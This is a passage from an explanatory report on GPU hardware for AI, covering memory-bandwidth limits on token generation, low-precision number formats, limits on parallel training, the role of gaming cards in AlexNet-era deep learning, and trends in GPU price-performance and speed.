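Some chips fall much further short. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, ran 7- and 8-billion-parameter models for a single user on four data-centre GPUs. The slowest, the L4, reached 81 percent of its bandwidth limit in the best case, while the H100 reached only 27 percent with the same model. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but generated text only about four times as fast. Chen attributes this to the time the CPU takes to start each of the many small programs that make up a model. This delay matters more when the GPU finishes each program quickly.

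His experiment supports only part of this explanation. When he recorded the sequence of programs once and replayed it without the CPU's help, the H100 became 26 percent faster but still reached only about a third of its limit. The remaining gap probably has more to do with his software and the small size of the model than with fast memory. In the *Fearless Concurrency* tests, a B200, which has more than twice the H100's bandwidth, reached 67 percent of its limit with a 32-billion-parameter model.

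The limit applies to a single user and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. There are several ways around it:

- **Serving several people at once.** If eight people use the 32-billion-parameter model together, the card reads each parameter once for all eight. Nobody gets more than 104 tokens a second, but the total can approach 830. Data centres do this constantly, which is one reason they get far more work out of a chip than a home user can.
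- **Using part of the model.** A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has about 21 billion and uses 3.6 billion for each token, so its speed limit is almost six times that of an ordinary model of the same size.
- **Guessing ahead.** A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This is called speculative decoding. It can beat the 104 tokens a second if enough of the guesses are right.
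- **Adding bandwidth.** *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that even the data-centre chips with the fastest memory cannot exceed a few tens of tokens per second for one user of a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Companies can split the model over several chips, whose bandwidths add up, or use special chips that hold the parameters in on-chip memory.

### Tensor cores and smaller numbers

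An ordinary GPU arithmetic unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017, Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small matrices in a single operation. Each first-generation tensor core could multiply two 4-by-4 matrices and add a third every cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes each generation. The A100's ordinary units could do 19.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and its tensor cores could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations. Tensor cores only help with work that fits into matrix blocks, which includes nearly all the work in a neural network.

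Part of that sixteenfold gain came from using numbers with fewer bits. Halving the bits doubles the maximum rate at which numbers can be written. It also makes the circuits smaller, because the area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits it handles.

A floating-point number, the usual format for decimals, has some bits for its digits and others for its exponent, which says how large or small the number is. Formats with the same number of bits can divide them differently:

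| Format | Bytes | What it offers | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 | About seven digits, and sizes up to 10³⁸ | Slow, and takes the most memory |
| FP16 | 2 | About three digits | Nothing above 65,504 fits, and very small gradients become zero |
| BF16 | 2 | Same range of sizes as FP32 | Only two to three digits |
| FP8 | 1 | Half the memory of 16-bit formats | Needs scaling factors, and training can become unstable |
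| FP4 | 0.5 | A quarter of the memory of 16-bit formats | Only 15 different values, so accuracy usually suffers |

Rounding errors can also build up. If a computer adds up 3,000 ones in FP16, one at a time, the total sticks at 2,048, because the format can't represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. Tensor cores avoid this by multiplying 16-bit numbers and keeping the running total in 32 bits. In FP16 training, developers also multiply the network's error by a large constant so that small gradients don't round to zero, then divide the gradients by the same constant.

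A 4-bit format has only 15 values, so Nvidia's version, NVFP4, gives each small block of parameters its own scaling factor. The values can then cover a narrow range in one block and a wide range in the next. Knoop and Holtmann found that models on consumer cards ran 1.6 times faster with NVFP4 than with BF16, with quality 2 to 4 percent lower. The quality figure is partly a result of their method, since they ruled out formats that reduced quality by more than 2 to 4 percentage points.

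Their speed-up was also well short of fourfold, and the software seems to matter a great deal. Chen tried three 4-bit packages on the L4, all of which shrank the parameters to about a quarter of their size. The 16-bit model took 62 milliseconds per token and the 4-bit versions took 59, 45 and 17, so only the last ran nearly four times as fast.

These gains will run out. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave each number with a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that chipmakers can keep speeding up chips this way.

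### Limits on parallel training

The simplest way to divide training among many chips is to give each chip a copy of the model and a share of the batch. Each chip computes a gradient from its own examples, and the chips average their gradients before updating their copies of the model. Models too large for one chip must also be split, either between layers or within each layer. Splitting within layers is more demanding because the chips have to exchange results at every layer.

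A model with 8 billion parameters has a gradient of 16 GB at 16 bits. With the usual method of averaging gradients across chips, each chip sends nearly twice that, about 32 GB, at every step. The links between H100s in one server carry about 450 GB a second in each direction, so the transfer takes 0.07 seconds. Over the slot that connects a gaming card to a PC, which carries at most 64 GB a second, the same transfer takes half a second.

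The exchange matters less when each chip does more arithmetic between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak needs 1.3 seconds to process 8,192 tokens, so a 0.07-second exchange is a small delay. With 1,024 tokens, the arithmetic takes only 0.17 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.07 seconds. Chips can overlap some of the exchange with the arithmetic, but splitting a fixed-size batch across more chips eventually stops helping.

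The obvious remedy is a larger batch, but increasing the batch helps little beyond the critical batch size. The gradient from a few examples is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the noise by B. While noise dominates, doubling the batch allows steps almost twice as large, so training needs about half as many. Once the estimate is good, more examples barely improve it, and the steps can't get much larger without overshooting.

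Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI turned this into a formula in 2018. If Σ is the covariance of the gradients from single examples (how much they vary) and G is the true gradient, then noise and signal are equally strong when tr(Σ)/B = |G|², or

B = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance. This B is the simplified noise scale, which they offered as an estimate of the critical batch size, B_c. In their model, the number of steps needed to reach a given result is proportional to 1 + B_c/B, and the number of examples is proportional to 1 + B/B_c. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps and examples. At ten times that size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum number of examples. Using ten times as many chips to train at the larger size would therefore cut the training time by at most 45 percent and require 5.5 times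 as much computation.

Later researchers kept the idea of a critical batch size but mostly stopped using the formula to estimate it. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that the formula assumes a simple training method that language-model developers don't use, and an error surface that curves equally in every direction. They measured the critical size directly instead. They continued training from saved stages of two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using various batch sizes for 2 billion tokens each, and looked for the largest batch that did no worse than the smaller ones.

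The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues then retrained the smaller model, enlarging the batch during training, and got a slightly better result in 43 percent fewer steps. Their exact numbers depend on how much loss of quality counts as "no worse", and they admit they chose that threshold arbitrarily. Both models also come from one family. But the practical test is good evidence that batches can be much larger than the old formula suggested. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) still treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, but not an exact estimate.

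The critical batch size seems to depend mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the size of the model. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier experiments that the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. Under this rule, ten times as much data allows a batch about three times as large, so the number of steps still more than triples, and these steps have to run one after another.

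A batch of 17 million tokens is large enough to split across many chips. With 16,384 chips, each one processes about 1,000 tokens per step. By the arithmetic above, communication begins to take a serious share of the time at roughly that number of tokens per chip.

### Work that GPUs do badly

Branching code can run slowly on a graphics processor. *GPU Microarchitecture Note Set 6*, from Louisiana State University, describes a program in which odd-numbered threads add 10 to a number and even-numbered threads subtract 10. A warp can carry out only one instruction at a time, so it does the additions while half its threads wait, then the subtractions while the other half wait. If all 32 threads in a warp take different paths, the warp can run 32 times slower.

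Chess search branches in this way because the program's next step depends on the result at each position. This is one reason Stockfish runs on CPUs. A rival program, Leela Chess Zero, runs on GPUs, but it examines far fewer positions and evaluates each with a large neural network.

Multiplying by zero is wasted work, so a network with 90 percent of its weights at zero could in principle run ten times faster. But if the zeros are scattered at random, the threads of a warp have different amounts of work and need data from all over memory. Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros since 2020, but only when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, with at least two in every group of four numbers.

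A GPU is also poor at any long calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives the example of a single thread that reads 16 bytes and does 16,000 operations. Under the roofline model, which assumes enough parallel work to fill the chip, its arithmetic intensity of 1,000 operations per byte would be ideal, but nearly all of the chip sits idle because there is only one thread.

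Language models that reason step by step before answering have a version of this problem. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a model has to generate them one at a time. At 104 tokens a second, 20,000 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes. If there is enough memory, the card's idle arithmetic units could work on dozens of other attempts at the same question in the meantime. Taking the most common answer from these attempts often improves accuracy, but it doesn't make any single attempt finish sooner.

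## Whether gaming cards brought deep learning forward

In 2012, AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points after less than a week of training on two graphics cards made for video games. Many people date the deep learning boom from that win. The claim that gaming cards brought the boom forward has four parts:

1. Most of the methods already existed.
2. Researchers didn't have enough computing power to use them on a large scale.
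3. Gaming cards supplied that power at a price a university group could pay.
4. Nothing else would have supplied it as soon.

Good evidence supports most of this argument. The weakest part is the claim that there was no alternative, and the estimate of years saved depends on that claim.

### Old methods and slow computers

By the 1980s, researchers had backpropagation, still the standard way to compute a network's gradient. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image. Yet twenty years later, most neural networks were still small. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009) listed several recent ones with between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters. Raina, Madhavan and Ng, who wrote the paper, wanted to train one with 100 million,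 but training could take weeks on an ordinary processor.

Researchers may also have used small networks because large ones didn't work. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested this with the simplest design, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. They trained the network by ordinary backpropagation on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. To get more examples, they stretched, rotated and warped the pictures before each pass, as other researchers had done in 2003.

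The smallest network, with 1.3 million parameters, misread 0.49 percent of the test digits, and the best, with 12 million, misread 0.35 percent. The previous record, set by a more complicated method, was 0.39 percent. A lead of four digits in 10,000 could easily be luck, but the result shows that an old, simple method could match more complicated ones if it had enough computation.

The best network took 114.5 hours to train on a GTX 280, a gaming card from 2008. The card ran the main training routines 40 times faster than the processor in the same computer, and training the network on that processor would have taken roughly six months.

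### Early experiments on graphics cards

Researchers had been trying graphics cards for several years by then. In 2004, Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used one for the matrix multiplications in a network that found text in pictures. In 2006, Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft trained convolutional networks on one. Programmers at the time had to express their calculations as drawing operations, which made the programs hard to write and harder to debug. Cireşan and colleagues describe the speed-ups from this period as "relatively modest".

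Nvidia removed that obstacle in 2007 with CUDA, which let people program its cards in a language much like C. Two years later, Raina and colleagues used CUDA and a GTX 280 to train restricted Boltzmann machines, simple networks that learn patterns from data without labels. They timed how long the card and a dual-core processor took to go through a million examples:

| Inputs × hidden units | Dual-core CPU | Graphics card | Speed-up |
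|---|---|---|---|
| 576 × 1,024 | 8.3 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 |
| 1,024 × 4,096 | 50 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 16.2 |
| 2,304 × 16,000 | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 |
| 4,096 × 11,008 | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 |

The well-known speed-up of "up to 70 times" is due in large part to the processor's poor performance on large networks. The network in the last row has about 11 times as many parameters as the one in the second row. The card took 9 times as long to train the larger network, and the processor took 42 times as long. If the processor's time had grown in proportion to the network's size, the card would have been only about 19 times faster. For networks in which each unit takes input from only one patch of the picture, Raina and colleagues measured speed-ups of about 10 times.

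Other researchers' figures varied just as widely. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports a speed-up of more than 50 times, and *Massively Deep Artificial Neural Networks for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2015) reports more than 20. These figures depend on which processor the researchers chose and how well they programmed it.

### Intel's objection

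Intel researchers thought most comparisons showing graphics chips to be about 100 times faster than processors were unfair. In *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010) took 14 common calculations, tuned most of them for both kinds of chip, and ran them on a GTX 280 graphics card and a quad-core Intel i7-960 processor. The card was only 2.5 times faster on average. Its largest advantage was in detecting collisions between objects, where it was 15 times faster and could use circuits meant for drawing textures. Sorting and a game-physics calculation ran faster on the processor.

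Lee and colleagues gave two explanations for the much larger speed-ups others had reported. Some researchers had compared a fast card with a laptop processor, and many had compared carefully tuned GPU programs with untuned CPU programs.

Intel sold processors and so had an interest in this result. But the test favoured the card by leaving out the time needed to copy data to it. In lecture slides on GPU design, Black-Schaffer calls the study "quite honest from all appearances". Feldman (2010), in *GPU Computing II*, pointed to a second sceptical comparison, from Georgia Tech.

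The objection probably applies to the handwriting experiment. The GTX 280 had a peak speed of 933 billion operations a second, about 11 times that of the computer's quad-core processor, which could do about 85 billion. Cireşan and colleagues considered spreading the work over the four cores, which they said was not easy, and using instructions that handle four numbers at once, which they said would not help enough. Together, these changes could in theory have made the processor's program 16 times faster and cut the graphics card's advantage from 40 times to 2.5 times. The real gain would have been smaller, because the network was too big for the processor's cache and the processor would often have waited for memory.

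For neural networks, the results for two of the 14 calculations matter more than the average. The card was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster at convolution, the sliding-filter operation in convolutional networks. These speed-ups from one card are useful but far below 70-fold. However, a desktop computer can hold several cards, and Nvidia's next generations were much faster than the GTX 280.

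### AlexNet without its graphics cards

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network that became known as AlexNet. It had 60 million parameters and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, which cost about $500 each when they came out in 2010.

One can estimate how long the same job would have taken on a good home processor. Each card could do 1,581 billion operations a second according to *nVidia GeForce GTX 580* (2011), so the pair could do 3,162 billion. Intel had recently doubled the arithmetic its cores could do per clock tick, as Rupp, in *CPU, GPU and MIC Hardware Characteristics over Time*, describes. A quad-core chip of 2012 could do 16 operations per core per tick, and at 3.5 GHz its peak was

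4 × 3.5 × 16 = 224 billion operations a second.

The cards' peak was therefore about 14 times higher, and the processor would have needed 10 to 12 weeks.

Real programs don't reach peak speed, and graphics cards tend to fall further short of it than processors do. *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013) reports about 800 to 1,000 billion operations a second on an overclocked GTX 580 doing the main calculations of a neural network. In Intel's test, the processor reached 92 percent of its peak on matrix multiplication. With these figures, the gap shrinks to 8 to 10 times, and training on processors takes six to eight weeks. This assumes very well-written CPU software, which few research groups had.

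Designing a network like this takes more than one attempt, so speed mattered even though a researcher could have waited two or three months for a single result. In a year, the two cards could complete about 66 such training runs, and the processor between five and eight. Brundage (2015) notes more generally in *Modeling Progress in AI* that faster hardware also speeds up the search for better methods, because researchers can try more ideas.

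The obvious alternative was to use more computers. Fourteen quad-core PCs had about the same peak speed as the two cards, but they would have had to exchange gradients over a network. AlexNet's gradient takes up 240 MB at 32 bits, so to average it, each PC would have had to send about 450 MB at every step, which takes about 3.6 seconds over ordinary Ethernet. The two cards finished a whole step in about 0.6 seconds. Over the roughly 840,000 steps of training, fourteen PCs working this way would have needed nearly six weeks, which is only about twice as fast as one PC. Splitting the neural network between the machines could have cut the traffic, but hardly anyone outside large companies had the software to do it.

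### Sixteen thousand cores and twelve gaming cards

Google had such software, and in the same year it trained an even larger network entirely on CPUs. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012) describes the network, which had a billion parameters and was trained on 1,000 machines using unlabelled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. Even without labels, one unit learned to respond to faces and another to cats.

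A year later, a mostly Stanford group built a close copy on gaming cards. Comparing the two projects is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether gaming cards brought deep learning forward. Andrew Ng worked on both, and Google's Quoc Le helped the Stanford group reproduce his results.

| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 |
| Hardware doing the training | 16,000 CPU cores | 12 GTX 680 cards |
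| Time for about a billion parameters | 3 days | "a couple of days" |
| Network between machines | Not specified | InfiniBand, 56 gigabits a second |
| Best unit's accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% (1.8 billion parameters) |

Both groups used nearly the same network design and training goal, and each used 10 million YouTube pictures of 200 by 200 pixels. But Google trained all the layers together and ran five copies of the network, which sent their updates without waiting for one another. The Stanford group trained one layer at a time and synchronized all its cards. The Stanford network was also larger and was tested on slightly different pictures, so its higher accuracy is not evidence that networks learn better on graphics cards.

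Neither group published a cost. The GTX 680 sold for about $500, so twelve cost roughly $6,000, not counting the three servers and the network equipment. A thousand servers at only $2,000 each would have cost $2 million. Google already owned its machines and could use them for other work afterwards, so the experiment cost it far less than that, but for a university the difference in price decided whether such an experiment was affordable.

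The comparison is a misleading measure of chip speed. If Google's cores were about as fast as those in Intel's test, the cluster had a peak of about 400 trillion operations a second. Coates and colleagues give a figure of about 1 trillion operations a second for a GTX 680 running well-written code, or 12 trillion for all twelve cards. By these figures, Google's cluster could do about thirty times as much arithmetic per second, yet it took slightly longer. Most of its capacity must have gone unused, probably because the machines spent so long exchanging data and waiting for it.

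The cards are therefore only part of the explanation. Coates and colleagues estimate that sending 1 GB of parameters over ordinary Ethernet takes at least 8 seconds. InfiniBand, a kind of network made for supercomputers, can do it in about 0.14 seconds. The Stanford group also put a lot of work into its software, with a co-author from Nvidia. The first version ran at 300 billion operations a second on cards capable of more than a trillion. The gaming cards fit enough computing power into three machines to make a fast network between them affordable.

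The Stanford group then used 16 machines to train a network with 11 billion parameters. Its best units scored 86.5 percent on faces and 69.4 percent on cats, lower than the smaller network's 88.2 and 73.0 percent. Computing power was no longer the main limit for this kind of learning without labels.

### Labelled pictures and new training methods

AlexNet was trained on a very large set of labelled photographs, which neither of those networks used. ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009, supplied more than a million of them for the contest. MNIST had 60,000 small pictures of digits. A network with 60 million parameters could have memorised a set of photographs that small, and would then have failed on new ones.

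AlexNet also depended on its training data, which limits how much credit gaming cards deserve. It was trained on pictures from the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, so even much faster hardware in 2006 would probably not have produced it that year. But the data can't explain why AlexNet won, because every other team in the contest had the same pictures.

AlexNet's basic design already existed, but some of its methods were recent. Its units used a simpler formula than earlier ones, which made training faster. Its designers also used dropout, a technique they had introduced that year, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Without dropout, the network would have made more mistakes on new pictures, though it would quite possibly still have won, given its margin of more than ten points.

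The effect of the methods is hard to separate from that of the hardware, because the same group had developed its methods on graphics cards. Brundage cites Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in several areas of computing, in which better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The review covered other problems, such as chess, so it is only a rough guide to what to expect for neural networks.

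AlexNet probably needed ImageNet's labelled pictures, the gaming cards and some of the new methods together. Such a result was unlikely before ImageNet, and the cards made it possible for a small group to achieve it within three years.

### The hardware lottery

Gaming cards may have influenced which ideas succeeded as well as when. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" that a research idea can win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if other ideas are just as good. One of her main examples is neural networks, which were poorly suited to the processors of the 1980s and 1990s, so for decades they looked like a worse idea than they were.

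In the Stanford project, hardware shaped the network's design in a small but clear way. Each unit in the Google network looked at its own small region of the picture, and the resulting irregular calculations ran slowly on the cards. Coates and colleagues changed the network so that the units in each block shared a region, which turned the calculation into a series of ordinary matrix multiplications. They aimed for blocks of 96 units because that size ran well on Nvidia's chips. AlexNet's designers likewise split their network into two halves because it didn't fit in the 3 GB of memory on one card.

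Software also mattered. Black-Schaffer's slides compare two top chips of 2009, a quad-core Intel processor with a peak of 106 billion operations a second and AMD's Radeon 5870 with 2,720 billion. The AMD card had nearly three times the peak speed of the GTX 280 that Raina and Cireşan used, but it played almost no part in early deep learning because researchers were writing their programs in CUDA, which ran only on Nvidia's cards.

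Hooker's view is persuasive as an account of how neural networks were delayed. It is much harder to show that a better idea failed because graphics cards couldn't run it, since nobody has built that idea at large scale. Hooker's view also calls for caution because Google's network worked on CPUs alone, so large neural networks did not depend entirely on graphics cards.

### A world without video games

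If nobody had ever bought a computer to play games, how much later would a neural network have won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin? Engineers, film studios and scientists would still have bought graphics and parallel chips, but in small numbers and at high prices. In this scenario, ImageNet still appears on time, CPUs improve as they really did, and internet companies build the same data centres.

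Without gaming cards, the delay to deep learning would have been shortest if companies had used their own clusters. Google trained its billion-parameter network months before AlexNet won, so it had the computing power to train something like AlexNet in 2012. Its researchers would still have needed to choose labelled pictures over unlabelled ones and find the right training methods, which they might have done within a year or so.

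Server processors could also have trained AlexNet. Two eight-core, 2.9 GHz Intel server chips from 2012 had a combined peak of about 742 billion operations a second, and at that speed training would have taken a little over three weeks. The chips cost about $2,000 each, so a well-funded laboratory could have bought several pairs and run different experiments on each pair.

Intel doubled the arithmetic per core again in 2014, according to Rupp, and by 2016 its largest server chips had 22 cores. At 2.2 GHz, a pair of them could do

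2 × 22 × 2.2 × 32 ≈ 3,100 billion operations a second,

which is almost exactly what AlexNet's two gaming cards could do. They arrived four years after AlexNet and cost about eight times as much as the cards had. A researcher who insisted on the same speed in one machine would have had to wait until then.

Rupp also finds that the CPUs of 2016 did about as many operations per clock tick as the GPUs of 2007 and 2008, which suggests a longer delay of eight or nine years. This comparison shows how long CPUs took to become as parallel as the cards that Raina and Cireşan had used, but it overstates the delay because CPUs run at higher clock speeds and researchers can use more than one.

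Without gaming cards, someone might also have built a different chip. Intel's Xeon Phi, from 2012, had about 60 simple CPU cores and a peak of 2.0 trillion operations a second, compared with 3.5 trillion for Nvidia's Tesla K20, according to *Heterogeneous computing architecture for fast detection of SNP-SNP interactions*. Stream HPC, a consultancy, listed the Phi at $2,649 and the K20 at $3,199. The Phi was fast enough for AlexNet, though it offered only about a quarter as much peak arithmetic per dollar as a GTX 580. Its design also grew out of a graphics chip Intel had planned for gamers, so it might not have existed without a gaming market.

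Google's TPU is a safer example of an alternative to gaming cards. The first version went into Google's data centres in 2015 but could only run networks that had already been trained. A version that could train them followed in 2017. But Google designed these chips because neural networks had already become useful to it, and without gaming cards it might have started later.

A delay of one to five years seems reasonable, with two or three years the most likely. The delay would have been about one year if a company with a large cluster had taken an early interest in labelled pictures and published what it found. It would have been about five years if research had slowed because each experiment took weeks, and neural networks had stayed out of fashion until one server could train a large one in a few days. A ten-year delay is unlikely because the companies with clusters would also have had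 to ignore neural networks, and Google was already working on them.

A lack of gaming cards might have affected who did the research for longer than it delayed progress. Krizhevsky was a graduate student at the University of Toronto when he trained AlexNet, on cards that anyone could buy in a shop. Without them, the first convincing results would probably have come from a few companies with their own data centres, and university groups would have found it much harder to check those results or try something different.

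## How fast graphics processors improve

AlexNet's designers trained it on the GTX 580, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2010. The RTX 5090, the top gaming card of 2025, does 32-bit arithmetic about 66 times faster, but it reads its memory only 9 times faster and costs four times as much. Graphics processors improve at different rates by different measures, and published rates range from a doubling every ten months to one every nine years.

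Most published rates use peak speed, the number of operations per second that a manufacturer quotes for a chip at a given precision. Dividing peak speed by price gives price-performance, and dividing it by power draw gives energy efficiency. Memory size and bandwidth are separate measures. Buyers care most about realised speed, which is how quickly a chip finishes an actual job, but it is hard to track over long periods because nobody runs today's models on chips from 2010.

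A quantity that grows at a rate g each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 41 percent a year, it doubles every two years, and at 7 percent, it doubles every ten.

### Price-performance up to 2021

The usual baseline is a 2022 estimate by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They merged two lists of graphics processors (GPUs) into a sample of 470 models from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted an exponential trend to 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. Earlier estimates of the doubling time for GPUs, from smaller samples, ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years.

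Price-performance doubled every 2.07 years in a smaller group of 26 graphics processor models that researchers had used for well-known AI systems. It doubled every 2.95 years in another group of 57 "top" models, which offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in the month they came out.

The 2.07-year figure is only weak evidence that chips for AI improved faster than others, because its confidence interval, 1.54 to 3.13 years, includes the overall figure. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that AI laboratories had been spending more to get top chips, which would make the trend look steeper even if the chips improved no faster. They recommended about 2.5 years as the general rate.

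### Nvidia's data-centre chips

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied the chips that AI companies mostly buy. Their sample has 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025, and they fitted an exponential trend to each measure separately:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
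| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power draw | 5% | 15 years |
| 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Memory size per dollar | 9% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 years |

The per-dollar figures are less certain than the others because Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips and the researchers found none for about a third of them.

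The 16-bit speed of each year's fastest chip doubled every 1.32 years, a little faster than for the whole group. Its price also rose faster, by 23 percent a year, and its power draw rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Its 16-bit speed per watt doubled every 1.57 years. Energy efficiency has improved faster than value for money because prices have risen faster than power draw.

The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, as Nvidia has given more of each chip to low-precision arithmetic. That speed matters for scientific simulations but hardly at all for AI.

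Some of the growth in 16-bit and 32-bit speed came from one-off changes. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speed of the older ones. Their 16-bit trend therefore includes the switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and the arrival of tensor cores in 2017. The 32-bit trend got a similar boost in 2020, when tensor cores began to support TF32, a format with the range of a 32-bit number but only about three digits of accuracy. The trends fairly describe what AI developers gained from new chips, but anyone who extends them into the future assumes that more changes of this size will follow.

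### What buyers got for their money

In 2026, Epoch AI published a price-performance series that gives more weight to the AI chips that sold most, unlike a simple list of chips, which counts a model that hardly anyone bought as much as a best-seller. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch divided the total peak speed of all AI chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers had paid in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance grew by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years.

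The growth was uneven. Until mid-2024 most spending went to the H100 and its close relative the H200, and price-performance rose by only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which took about four-fifths of spending in the last quarter of 2025. Twelve quarters with one large change in the middle are weak evidence for a trend. From the first quarter to the last, price-performance rose by about 40 percent a year, well below the fitted 49 percent.

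Epoch AI scored each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gets the same score, so the series leaves out gains from smaller number formats unless halving the bits more than doubles the speed. It includes some of these gains because of the GB300, the best-selling chip at the end of 2025. The GB300 belongs to the same generation as Nvidia's B300, which can do 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. The B300 would therefore score 56,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 at 8 bits.

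Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a 2016 chip that scores about 300. Only the GB300's 4-bit score fits that ratio, so some of the late surge in performance helps only developers whose models work well with 4-bit numbers.

Prices also distort comparisons between companies. Google builds TPUs largely for its own use, so Epoch AI priced the TPU v6e at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. On those prices, the TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times as much performance per dollar as the H100.

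### Huang's law

Speaking about simulations of molecules at Nvidia's annual conference in 2018, chief executive Jensen Huang said the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, while Moore's law would have made them 10 times faster. That is a doubling every 1.1 years. The Chip Letter quotes the speech in *There's a new law going on*. According to Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on Nvidia's blog, the magazine IEEE Spectrum was the first to call this "Huang's law".

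In its later versions of the law, which are about AI, Nvidia claims even faster growth. In 2024 the company presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second for the P100 to 20,000 trillion for the B200, a Blackwell chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this compares 16-bit operations on the old chip with 4-bit operations on the new one. The B200 figure also includes the gain from sparsity, or skipping zeros, which in theory doubles the speed.

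Without sparsity, the B200's figure falls to 10,000 trillion. Each doubling of the bits roughly halves the speed, so at 16 bits it falls to 2,500 trillion. That is about 130 times the P100's speed, a doubling every 1.1 years. This is close to Huang's original rate, but the B200 is two very large pieces of silicon joined together. Per piece, the gain is about 66 times, a doubling every 1.3 years.

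### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, has broken the gain down into its sources. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, started from the K20X of 2012, which could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, and ended with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the comparison to the B200. The factors multiply, so the last column gives each one as a number of doublings:

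| Source of the gain | To the H100 (10 years) | To the B200 (12 years) | Doublings in 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 32× | 5.0 |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× | 1.6 |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 1.0 |
| Two pieces of silicon | – | 2× | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,000× | 4,800× | 12.2 |

Dally rounds the total to 5,000. He says energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1,250 over the same 12 years, which means the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X.

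Manufacturing contributed less than the names of its processes suggest. Over these years the names went from "28 nanometre" to "4 nanometre", which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but the spacing of the wires on the chip shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Dally considers the spacing a more meaningful measure, and said in a lecture that the process names "are a little bit made up" (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, 2026).

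Most of these gains will be hard to repeat.

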